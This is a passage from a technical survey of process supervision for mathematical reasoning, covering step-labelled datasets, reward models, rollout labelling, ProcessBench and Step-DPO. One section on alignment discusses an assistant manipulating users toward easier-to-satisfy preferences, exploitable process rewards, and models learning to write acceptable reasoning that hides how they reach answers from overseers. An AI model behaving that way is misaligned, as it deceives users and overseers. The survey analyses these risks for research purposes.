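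The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, nearly 50 times as many solutions as DeepMind's dataset. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data, leaving 500 for testing.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), like Lightman and colleagues, uses labels only up to the first wrong step because a step's correctness may be ambiguous after an earlier error. For example, if step three gives 7 × 8 as 54 and step four subtracts 4 to get 50, the subtraction is correct but the value is wrong. Uesato and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by labeling whether all steps so far were correct, so step four would count as incorrect.

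The process reward model estimates a probability $p_t$ that each step $t$ is correct. The score of a solution with $T$ steps is the probability that all of them are correct, which the team calculates as the product

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

If ten steps each have a probability of 0.98, the score is their product, 0.82. If one of the ten has a probability of 0.30 instead, the score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to move a solution far down the ranking. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67.

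### Choosing which solutions to label

A reward model learns little from labels on solutions with obvious errors. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for convincing wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. The team retrained the model several times during labelling and used the latest version to choose more solutions.

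Finding such solutions requires the answer key, so the team relied on outcome labels to choose which solutions received step labels. This selection also left PRM800K with far more wrong solutions than a random sample would contain. Training an outcome reward model on PRM800K alone would therefore have been problematic, so the team trained theirs on a separate set of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. That set had more than ten times as many solutions as PRM800K.

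Human labels were too expensive for a direct test of this selection strategy, so the team simulated it, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of those selected for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions and 20% were the most convincing of the remainder, right or wrong. The team estimated from lines fitted to the results that this active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

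The advantage seemed to shrink when the team selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, possibly because this selection was less varied. The team also retrained the small reward model between rounds, as it had when collecting the human labels, but this was unstable and gave no further improvement.

### Picking one solution from many

The team compared the reward models on the 500 test problems, using 1,860 solutions from the generator for each problem. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The team also tested all three methods on recent exams, with 100 solutions per problem. The exams included Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two contests of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

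| Test | Problems | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| The four exam sets together | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the process reward model chose correct solutions to 29 more problems than the outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that a weaker reward model scores highly. Across all the exams, the process reward model led by 9.1 points, or about 21 problems. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so its training on competition problems did not transfer well to them. But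 the individual exams are small, and in calculus the two reward models differ by only eight problems.

These results compare the best model the team could build with each kind of supervision. The training sets differed in size and in how the team chose the solutions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

### The same solutions with different labels

In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues isolated the effect of the type of label. They again used the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and trained small models that had been pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three reward models on each set, which differed only in their labels. One was trained on the large model's label for each step, one on its label for the whole solution, and one on an automatic check of the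 final answer.

The model trained on step labels was best at choosing among 500 solutions at every size of training set. The model trained on the large model's judgements of whole solutions did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the final-answer check labels as correct. These wrong labels therefore account for part of the advantage of training on step labels. The rest remains when the large model supplies both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so it comes from step labels showing where the error is.

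This is the most informative result of the two projects, but the labels came from a model. A small model may learn the consistent judgements of a similar, larger model more easily than those of many people. The experiment also measured only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the chosen solutions contained trace errors.

### Reconciling the two experiments

Lightman and colleagues say their experiment differed from DeepMind's in using a more capable base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. The amount of feedback probably matters, since DeepMind's 1,560 solutions could do little more than adjust an existing outcome reward model. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, step labels helped even with one solution per problem. But if that experiment used all 12,000 problems, its smallest training set was still nearly eight times the size of DeepMind's.

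Outcome labels are less reliable on harder problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), people checked solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model had reached the right final answer. These solutions contained wrong steps more often as the problems got harder, from GSM8K up to olympiad level. Outcome labels count such solutions as correct, and an outcome reward model learns to accept them, so its training labels are cleaner on GSM8K than on MATH.

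The method of choosing a solution may also matter. Uesato and colleagues added up the reward model's scores for all solutions with the same final answer, and chose the answer with the largest total. This tends to average out mistakes about individual solutions. OpenAI's method picks the single highest-scoring solution among as many as 1,860, which makes it more sensitive to weaknesses in the reward model. The exam results suggest that the number of solutions is only part of the explanation, because the process reward model had a large lead on the exams with just 100.

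Neither experiment shows that human step labels produce a better policy. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the generator unchanged and used the reward models only to choose among its solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train policies with reinforcement learning, but the final-answer error was 12.9% with the process reward model and 12.7% with the outcome reward model.

Even the advantage in picking solutions doesn't always appear with newer models. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K and had it choose among eight solutions from a model of the same size. Across seven tests, it picked a right answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. PRM800K's labels are for GPT-4's solutions, so they may be less useful for judging another model's mistakes, much as Mask-DPO worked less well on answers from another model.

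The same reward model was better at finding errors than two models trained on about three times as much data. It scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, against 46.5 for a model trained on step labels from a language model and 40.1 for one trained on rollout estimates, which label a step by whether solutions continued from it reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues explain the mismatch with final-answer accuracy by noting that a good process reward model may reject a solution that has a wrong step but a right answer, while a test based on final answers counts it as a success. Final-answer accuracy can therefore understate what a model learns from human step labels.

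Fan and colleagues trained a verifier without step labels, and it scored 85.2 on the same test, so human step labels are no longer necessary for finding errors of this kind. The difference in scores doesn't show that outcome labels are better, because this verifier used a newer base model and wrote out its reasoning.

### What a first-error label costs

Lightman and colleagues argue that finding the first error takes a person no more work than judging the whole solution. Someone who can't rely on an answer key has to check the steps in order until they either find a mistake, and know the solution is wrong, or reach the end and know it is correct. By then, they also have the information for the step labels. Similarly, marking errors or spans in long answers took annotators little or no more time than ranking the answers.

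The argument fails when a program can check the final answer, as it can for most problems in MATH and all those in GSM8K. Labeling the whole solution then takes almost no human effort, while a person still has to search for the mistake to label the steps. The relevant comparison is between a small set of step labels and a very large set of outcome labels, which is roughly what OpenAI's main experiment tested. Lightman and colleagues expect that more complex subjects will often lack easily checked answers, and the argument would apply there.

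### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Process supervision also appeals to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that outcome supervision can reward a model for reaching the right answer through reasoning that people would reject. Process supervision rewards each step that people approve of, so the model is more likely to reason in a way they can follow.

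Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss developers call an alignment tax. OpenAI describes process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it also led to more right answers. The evidence comes from picking among finished solutions, not from training a policy, and the claim leaves out the cost of the human labels.

Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, an action gets no higher rating for making users easier to please later. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not encourage it to. Developers who train on outcomes could penalise manipulation, but only the kinds they can detect.

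The argument depends on people being able to judge the steps. Automatic measures of power consumption and area are enough to score a finished chip layout, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

Mathematics is also a weak test of the argument, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, so both kinds of supervision discourage it. Manipulating a user, however, may well improve the user's rating. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the computation inside the model. Training on reasoning text might make it less informative to overseers, if the model learns to write acceptable steps that don't reflect how it reaches its answers.

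### Testing beyond mathematics

MATH and GSM8K no longer distinguish between leading models. Even the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues tested in early 2025 solved 96.7% of GSM8K problems and 87.1% of MATH problems by majority vote among eight solutions. At least one of the eight was right for 98.1% of GSM8K problems and 92.0% of MATH problems, so choosing among them with a perfect reward model could have added only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MATH.

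Whether step supervision in mathematics teaches a model to find errors in other subjects is a separate question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five datasets that could help to answer it:

| Dataset | Subject | What the annotations record |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | The step with a planted error, for 95 questions |
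| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry and physics | The first error in a solution meant to deceive, for 191 questions |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Faults in a model's long answers to 319 questions |
| CELS | Surgery, law and Lojban, a constructed language | A judgement on every sentence of 452 arguments |
| Python650 | Programming | Whether each of 648 programs is correct, and faults in explanations of them |

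A researcher could train a reward model on PRM800K and measure how well it finds these errors. Recchia and colleagues proposed this question but tested general-purpose models instead. The best models of early 2025 matched or beat the expert baselines on several datasets, though all of them scored well below the one for Lojban. The datasets are now more useful for testing weaker verifiers, or methods that help people check answers.

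CELS comes closest to sentence-level labels on ordinary prose, and it shows that errors can be much less clear-cut outside mathematics. The two reviewers of the surgery arguments disagreed on 479 of 2,383 sentences (20%). Recchia and colleagues excluded such sentences from their evaluation.

The argument about the cost of first-error labels assumes that anyone who can tell a solution is wrong has found its mistake. The expert baselines also bear on this assumption. On legal arguments, an expert recognised 82% of the flawed sentences but identified the same problem as the reference annotation in only 59%. For explanations of programs, the figures were 92% and 60%. On Lojban, which has a formal grammar, both were 87%. Some of the mismatches may not be the expert's mistakes, because a language model judged whether the two descriptions matched and a text may have several real faults.

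People disagree most about trace errors, the reasoning mistakes in solutions with correct final answers, which a check of the final answer can't detect. When explanations in Python650 correctly said whether a program works but gave faulty reasons, experts identified the same fault as the reference annotation in only 26% of cases. In grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed on 87% of solutions with right answers, but most of those solutions were correct throughout, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.34. Agreement beyond chance on the position of the first mistake was 0.915 for the training solutions, where mistakes were often clear-cut.

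## Step labels produced by models

People labeled 75,000 solutions step by step to make PRM800K. Models can also label steps, much as ANAH-v2 labels the sentences of factual answers. In one method, a model finishes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how often the final answer is right. In another, a language model reads the solution and judges each step. The two methods make different mistakes, and many of these don't show up in best-of-N, the usual test of reward models.

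### Eight completions from every step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right final answer. Their procedure needs no annotators, only problems with known answers:

1. Sample a solution and split it into steps.
2. After each step, have a model called the completer finish the solution N times.
3. Compare the N final answers with the answer key.
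4. Turn the number of right answers into a label for that step.

The result is a rollout estimate, which comes in two forms. If $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the final answers of the completions from step $i$, and $a^*$ is the right answer, then

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

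Suppose Mia buys five boxes of 12 pens, gives a quarter of the pens away and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much money she takes, and the right answer is $90. With eight completions from each step, a flawed solution might get these labels:

| Step | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five boxes hold 60 pens. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
| 2. A quarter of 60 is 15. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
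| 3. That leaves 35 pens. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 4. 35 pens at $2 each bring in $70. | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |
| 5. Mia takes $70. | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

The mistake is in step 3, since 60 − 15 is 45. In two completions, the model redid the subtraction and reached $90, so the hard label for step 3 is "correct" and the first error appears to be in step 4.

These five labels took 40 completions. Math-Shepherd used eight completions per step on about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. If those solutions averaged six steps, the dataset took about 21 million completions.

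The team used the labels to train a process reward model, and trained an outcome reward model on the final answers. When choosing among 256 solutions from Llama-2-70B, the process reward model was right on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, the outcome reward model on 40.4% and majority voting on 39.4%. The team also trained policies with PPO, giving a reward either at the end of each step or only at the end of the solution:

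| Policy and test | Before | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better in all four cases. Experiments with human step labels by Uesato and colleagues, and by Lightman and colleagues, had shown no such advantage in training a policy. Some of the advantage in these four cases may come from extra sampling, because the outcome reward model learned from one final answer per solution, while the process reward model's labels used eight more final answers for every step.

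### Searching for the first error

Step labels are mainly useful up to the first error, so there is no need to check every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs eight completions from the midpoint. If any completion reaches the right answer, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. It then halves the remaining part again. For a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ completions per check, this takes about $k\log_2 M$ completions instead of $kM$.

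In Mia's solution, the search would need to check only after steps 3 and 4, using 16 completions instead of 40. It would still place the error in step 4, because it relies on the same hard labels. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces, which reduces the number of completions from 128 to about 32.

OmegaPRM also stores every completion in a tree. It can search a completion with a wrong answer next, and it favours wrong completions from points where most others succeed. These resemble the convincing wrong solutions that OpenAI chose for its labellers. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled steps and the step-by-step method produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Binary search reduces the work only about fourfold for a solution of 16 pieces, so most of the difference must come from reusing completions. Many of the labelled steps share their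 opening text, so they are less varied than the same number of steps from separate solutions.

Luo and colleagues report that their method raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems. Unweighted majority voting among 64 solutions already reached 67.2%. Compared with unweighted voting, weighting the votes with the OmegaPRM reward model solved 11 more problems, and weighting them with a reward model trained on PRM800K solved 2 more.

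### A chance of success, whether or not the step is right

A person who labels a step judges whether it is right. A rollout estimate depends on what the completer does afterwards. Let $p$ be the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. The soft label estimates $p$, and the hard label is "correct" with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Chance of success from the step | 4 completions | 8 completions | 64 completions |
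|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

A wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten has $p = 0.1$, and so does a sound step followed by remaining steps that the completer gets right one time in ten. Sampling more completions cannot distinguish the two cases, and it makes the hard label "correct" for nearly every step.

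Math-Shepherd reports this effect on 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions. With more completions, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The completer also did noticeably worse when its training data left out the questions being labelled, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar problems.

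A reward model trained on step labels produced by models learns the labels' mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, but the reward model scored that step 40 out of 100. In the other, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and the reward model scored that step 89.

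Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found another sign that these models learn to predict success. They tried three ways of scoring a whole solution from its step scores. For a reward model trained on rollout estimates, the last step's score worked best for choosing among eight solutions (66.7%, against 65.9% for the product of all scores and 64.1% for the lowest). For one trained on human labels, the lowest score worked best. A prediction of success at the last step already takes the earlier steps into account. The solution has stated its answer by then, so the rollout estimate there is the same as the outcome label.

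### A direct test of finding errors

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly test how well models judge steps. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 open models, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more to get three who agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, so the benchmark probably lacks the most debatable cases.

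In one problem, the goal is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and ends with 28 instead of 152. The experts marked the step with the false rule. The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true.

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawless solutions a model passes and the share of errors it locates, so it penalises a model that approves everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every flawless GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. It scored 26.8, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 58.

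The experts also found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with right final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This makes rollout estimates even less reliable, because a completion that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a success.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from all three sources. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled the same solutions that the team had labelled with rollouts.

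| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Trace errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

The second and third rows differ only in the labels, so the judge's labels were better for learning to find errors. Human labels, which covered different solutions, did even better, most clearly on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95% of flawless solutions but located only 4% of the errors, while the model trained on human labels located 30%.

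The best-of-8 column ranks the last three rows in almost the opposite order, and anyone choosing a labelling method by that column alone would have picked rollouts. Best-of-8 checks only final answers, so a reward model can score lower for detecting an error in the trace. The last column shows how often each model detected these errors in ProcessBench. The best-of-8 scores are also very close together, and all are below majority voting's 66.2%.

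Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a model trained on these scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as a model trained on all the samples with the judge's labels. Filtering a larger set, from 3 million samples down to 1.5 million, raised the score from 40.2 to 66.5. The judge itself scored 61.2, so the filter seems to remove many of its mistakes. However, the larger experiment did not include a model trained on the judge's labels alone, so it is unclear how much the rollouts contributed.

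The filter also affected the choice between hard and soft labels. The two did equally well on ProcessBench before filtering, but afterwards soft labels did worse, scoring 49.3. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that soft labels worked better. A reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. They had removed questions that were too hard or too easy for their model, but had not used a judge to check the labels. This may explain the difference, because a soft label of 1/8 keeps some doubt about a wrong step from which one lucky completion reached the right answer. Once a judge has removed such cases, soft labels would mostly add unwarranted doubt about correct steps.

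### How wrong the labels are, and in which direction

Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels with human step labels from PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across seven completers, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%. These figures are far below Math-Shepherd's 86%, probably in part because GSM8K problems are easier.

Whether a label places the error too early or too late depends on how hard the question is for the completer. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran rollouts from four completers on the ProcessBench solutions and compared the results with the experts' marks. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the completer seldom solved. On questions it usually solved, the labels tended to place the error too late, most often by only a step or two. Most of the late labels from the stronger Qwen completer were on questions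 it usually solved, because it was good at repairing mistakes.

Ding and colleagues' method therefore uses only questions that the completer often solves. It treats every step as correct in solutions that reach the right answer, which saves 80 completions for a ten-step solution. In solutions with wrong answers, it gives a soft label to any step up to two places before the apparent error, dividing the label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capping the result at 1. If the completer solves Mia's problem seven times in eight, step 3 gets 0.25 / 0.875, or about 0.29, instead of "correct", and step 2 keeps a label of 1.

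Xie and colleagues instead have a language model read each successful completion and discard it if it succeeded by correcting the step being labelled. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points for every completer. Because the filter can only change labels from "correct" to "incorrect", the gain shows that many wrong steps had been labelled correct. About three labels in ten were still wrong after filtering. In a second stage, the team trains a reward model, replaces labels that differ strongly from its predictions, and trains again. They do this three times.

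The table shows ProcessBench results for 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on each set of labels. The last two columns break down the result on OlympiadBench.

| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench | Errors located | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Ding and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter completer | 101,000 | 56.8 | 44.9% | 45.4% |
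| Ding and colleagues, three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, uncorrected | 128,000 | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, completions filtered | 128,000 | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, filtered and retrained | 128,000 | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |

Both corrections made rollout labels match human labels on the overall score, and Ding and colleagues report that theirs uses 6% of the compute of ordinary rollouts. But the corrected models rejected 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions to hard OlympiadBench problems, while the model trained on human labels rejected 13%. Used as rewards in training, such judgements would often penalise sound reasoning.

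Ding and colleagues report a gain from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the original language model when prompted to judge steps, so the difference includes the gain from training any reward model at all. They also designed their corrections after studying label noise on ProcessBench, which may favour their method on that test. Xie and colleagues' rise from 30.4 to 57.4 is a better measure of how much correcting labels can help, because all three of their models learned from the same solutions.

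### Errors that become visible later

A judge that reads a solution in order can also place the first error too late. Suppose step 2 reverses a ratio when setting up an equation, and step 5 concludes that a class has 7.5 children. The equation may look reasonable, so the judge accepts it and marks step 5 as the first error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with PRO, a method that prompts existing models and needs no training.

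PRO checks whether each step follows from the text before it and whether it supports the step after it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. The results help it choose the most likely origin.

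The team used four language models to compare PRO with Graph of Verification, which checks only forwards. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO located 0 to 5.8 percentage points more of the errors. The largest gain, with Qwen2.5-72B, was 12 more errors out of 207, but PRO also raised 13 more false alarms on 193 flawless solutions. On medical reasoning with planted errors, PRO located 8 to 15 points more of the errors but passed 2 to 11 points fewer of the flawless solutions.

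The clearest support for the idea comes from an arithmetic task of adjustable length. PRO scored slightly lower than the forward check on the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) but higher on the longest (56.5% against 46.6%). In a longer solution, an error can affect more steps before it becomes visible. Step labels from an ordinary model judge may therefore be least reliable on long solutions.

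### How well models locate errors

When prompted to find the first error in a solution, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, including 93.2 on its GSM8K problems and 82.4 on its Omni-MATH problems. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 61.9. Zhang and colleagues' trained reward model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3 in 2025. Fan and colleagues' much smaller verifier, which writes out its checks, reached 85.2 in 2026. Today's strongest models are far more capable than o1-mini and would probably score higher.

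Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored only 61.2 as a judge, yet its labels trained a better error-finder than labels from rollouts did. A judge at o1-mini's level should produce considerably better labels. It also needs to read each solution only once and can work without an answer key. Rollouts always need an answer key, so they cannot be used for open-ended tasks, as Luo and colleagues note.

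## Pairs of alternative next steps in reasoning

Most of the step labels discussed so far were used to train reward models, which then scored a policy's solutions. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy directly on step judgements. It applies the DPO loss to pairs of a wrong step and a correct one that could have replaced it.

### From a wrong solution to a step pair

Each pair takes three stages to build:

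1. **Collect errors.** The model solves problems with known answers, and the team keeps the solutions whose final answers are wrong. The prompt ends in "Step 1:", so the model numbers its steps.
2. **Find the first wrong step.** GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first mistake. This becomes the rejected step.
3. **Sample a replacement.** The same model continues several times from the correct steps before the mistake. The team keeps the continuations that reach the right answer and takes the first step of one of them as the preferred step.

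A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so GPT-4 or a person may also have to check the replacement step. Neither has to write a step, which avoids the trouble Uesato and colleagues had when they asked annotators for corrections.

The flawed solution to the problem about Mia's pens first goes wrong at step 3, so the record would be:

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared correct steps | Five boxes hold 60 pens. A quarter of 60 is 15. |
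| Preferred next step | That leaves 45 pens. |
| Rejected next step | That leaves 35 pens. |

### The loss on Mia's problem

Let $s_{<k}$ be the correct steps before the mistake, $s_w$ the preferred next step and $s_l$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(s_w) - \rho(s_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \rho(s) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, s_{<k})}$$

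This is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct steps moved into the prompt. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "That leaves 45 pens" from −3 to −2 and lowered the log-probability of "That leaves 35 pens" from −2.5 to −4. The log-ratios are +1 and −1.5. With β = 0.4, which the team used for most of its models, the loss is −log σ(1.0), or about 0.31.

The flawed solution could also serve as the rejected answer in an answer-level pair, with a separately written correct solution as the preferred one. The two methods would then treat its steps differently:

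| Step of the flawed solution | Answer-level DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five boxes hold 60 pens. | pushes down | uses as context |
| 2. A quarter of 60 is 15. | pushes down | uses as context |
| 3. That leaves 35 pens. | pushes down | pushes down |
| 4. 35 pens at $2 each bring in $70. | pushes down | leaves out |
| 5. Mia takes $70. | pushes down | leaves out |

Step-DPO no longer penalises the correct steps 1 and 2. Their probabilities can still change slightly because the update alters weights the model uses for every step.

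The two alternative steps differ by one number, and plain DPO can fail on texts this similar. But Step-DPO cuts the solution off after that step, so very little shared text follows the difference.

### Gains in 2024

The dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Models with more than 30 billion parameters were trained on it for four passes in batches of 128, or about 310 training steps. Accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems rose from 61.7% to 64.7% for a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B and from 56.9% to 59.5% for a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B. Models with 7 billion parameters gained 1.0 to 1.5 points. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rose from 69.4% to 70.8%, compared with 64.3% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

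Lai and colleagues also compared Step-DPO with answer-level DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each:

| Starting model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 64.7% |

When trained on equal numbers of pairs, the smaller model solved 40 more problems with Step-DPO than with DPO, and the larger model solved 80 more. However, a step pair takes more work to create because it also needs a judge to find the mistake and several new continuations, so the same resources would have produced more answer-level pairs.

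The source of the preferred step also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% when it learned from its own steps and 55.1% when it learned from GPT-4's corrections. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording is improbable under the model being trained, and that DPO has difficulty raising the probability of such text. Another possible reason is that the model has already reached the right answer from its own step, while a valid correction by GPT-4 may lead to a method that the smaller model can't finish. The gap is only 35 problems, but it agrees with the larger loss that Gu and colleagues found when they trained Mask-DPO on another model's answers.

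### Making errors at a chosen step

Step-DPO needs a judge that can find the first mistake. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from a correct solution and creating a mistake. It cuts the solution at a random step and has the model continue at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. It repeats this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer, so the error must lie after the cut.

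Using a high temperature throughout produced garbled text, so the team starts at 1.1 and adds 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. The method assumes that solutions with right answers have correct steps. The team checked 369 steps from 87 such solutions and found only two errors.

For these pairs, the loss covers everything after the cut, so it can still penalise correct steps that come before the error. The team mixes them with ordinary answer-level pairs. To separate the effect of the new pairs from that of having more data, they also trained with DPO on about as many answer-level pairs in total. The table shows accuracy on MATH:

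| Starting model | Before | DPO | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the team | 43.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 42.9% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, fine-tuned by the team | 55.8% | 57.6% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

Step-Controlled DPO did best in every row, but its lead over the better of the two DPO runs was 2.0 points in the first row and only 0.3 to 0.5 in the others. A possible weakness is that errors made at a high temperature may be slips that the model would seldom make in normal use. Step-DPO instead trains on mistakes from the model's ordinary solutions.

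### Using every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO learns from one step of each solution and ignores the rest, as well as needing GPT-4 or people to find errors. Their method goes back to pairs of whole solutions and gives each step its own weight in the gradient. If a reward model gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(preferred solution)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected solution)}$$

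Training therefore gives the most weight to the best steps of the preferred solution and the worst steps of the rejected one. A very large γ would put all the weight on one step, much as Step-DPO does.

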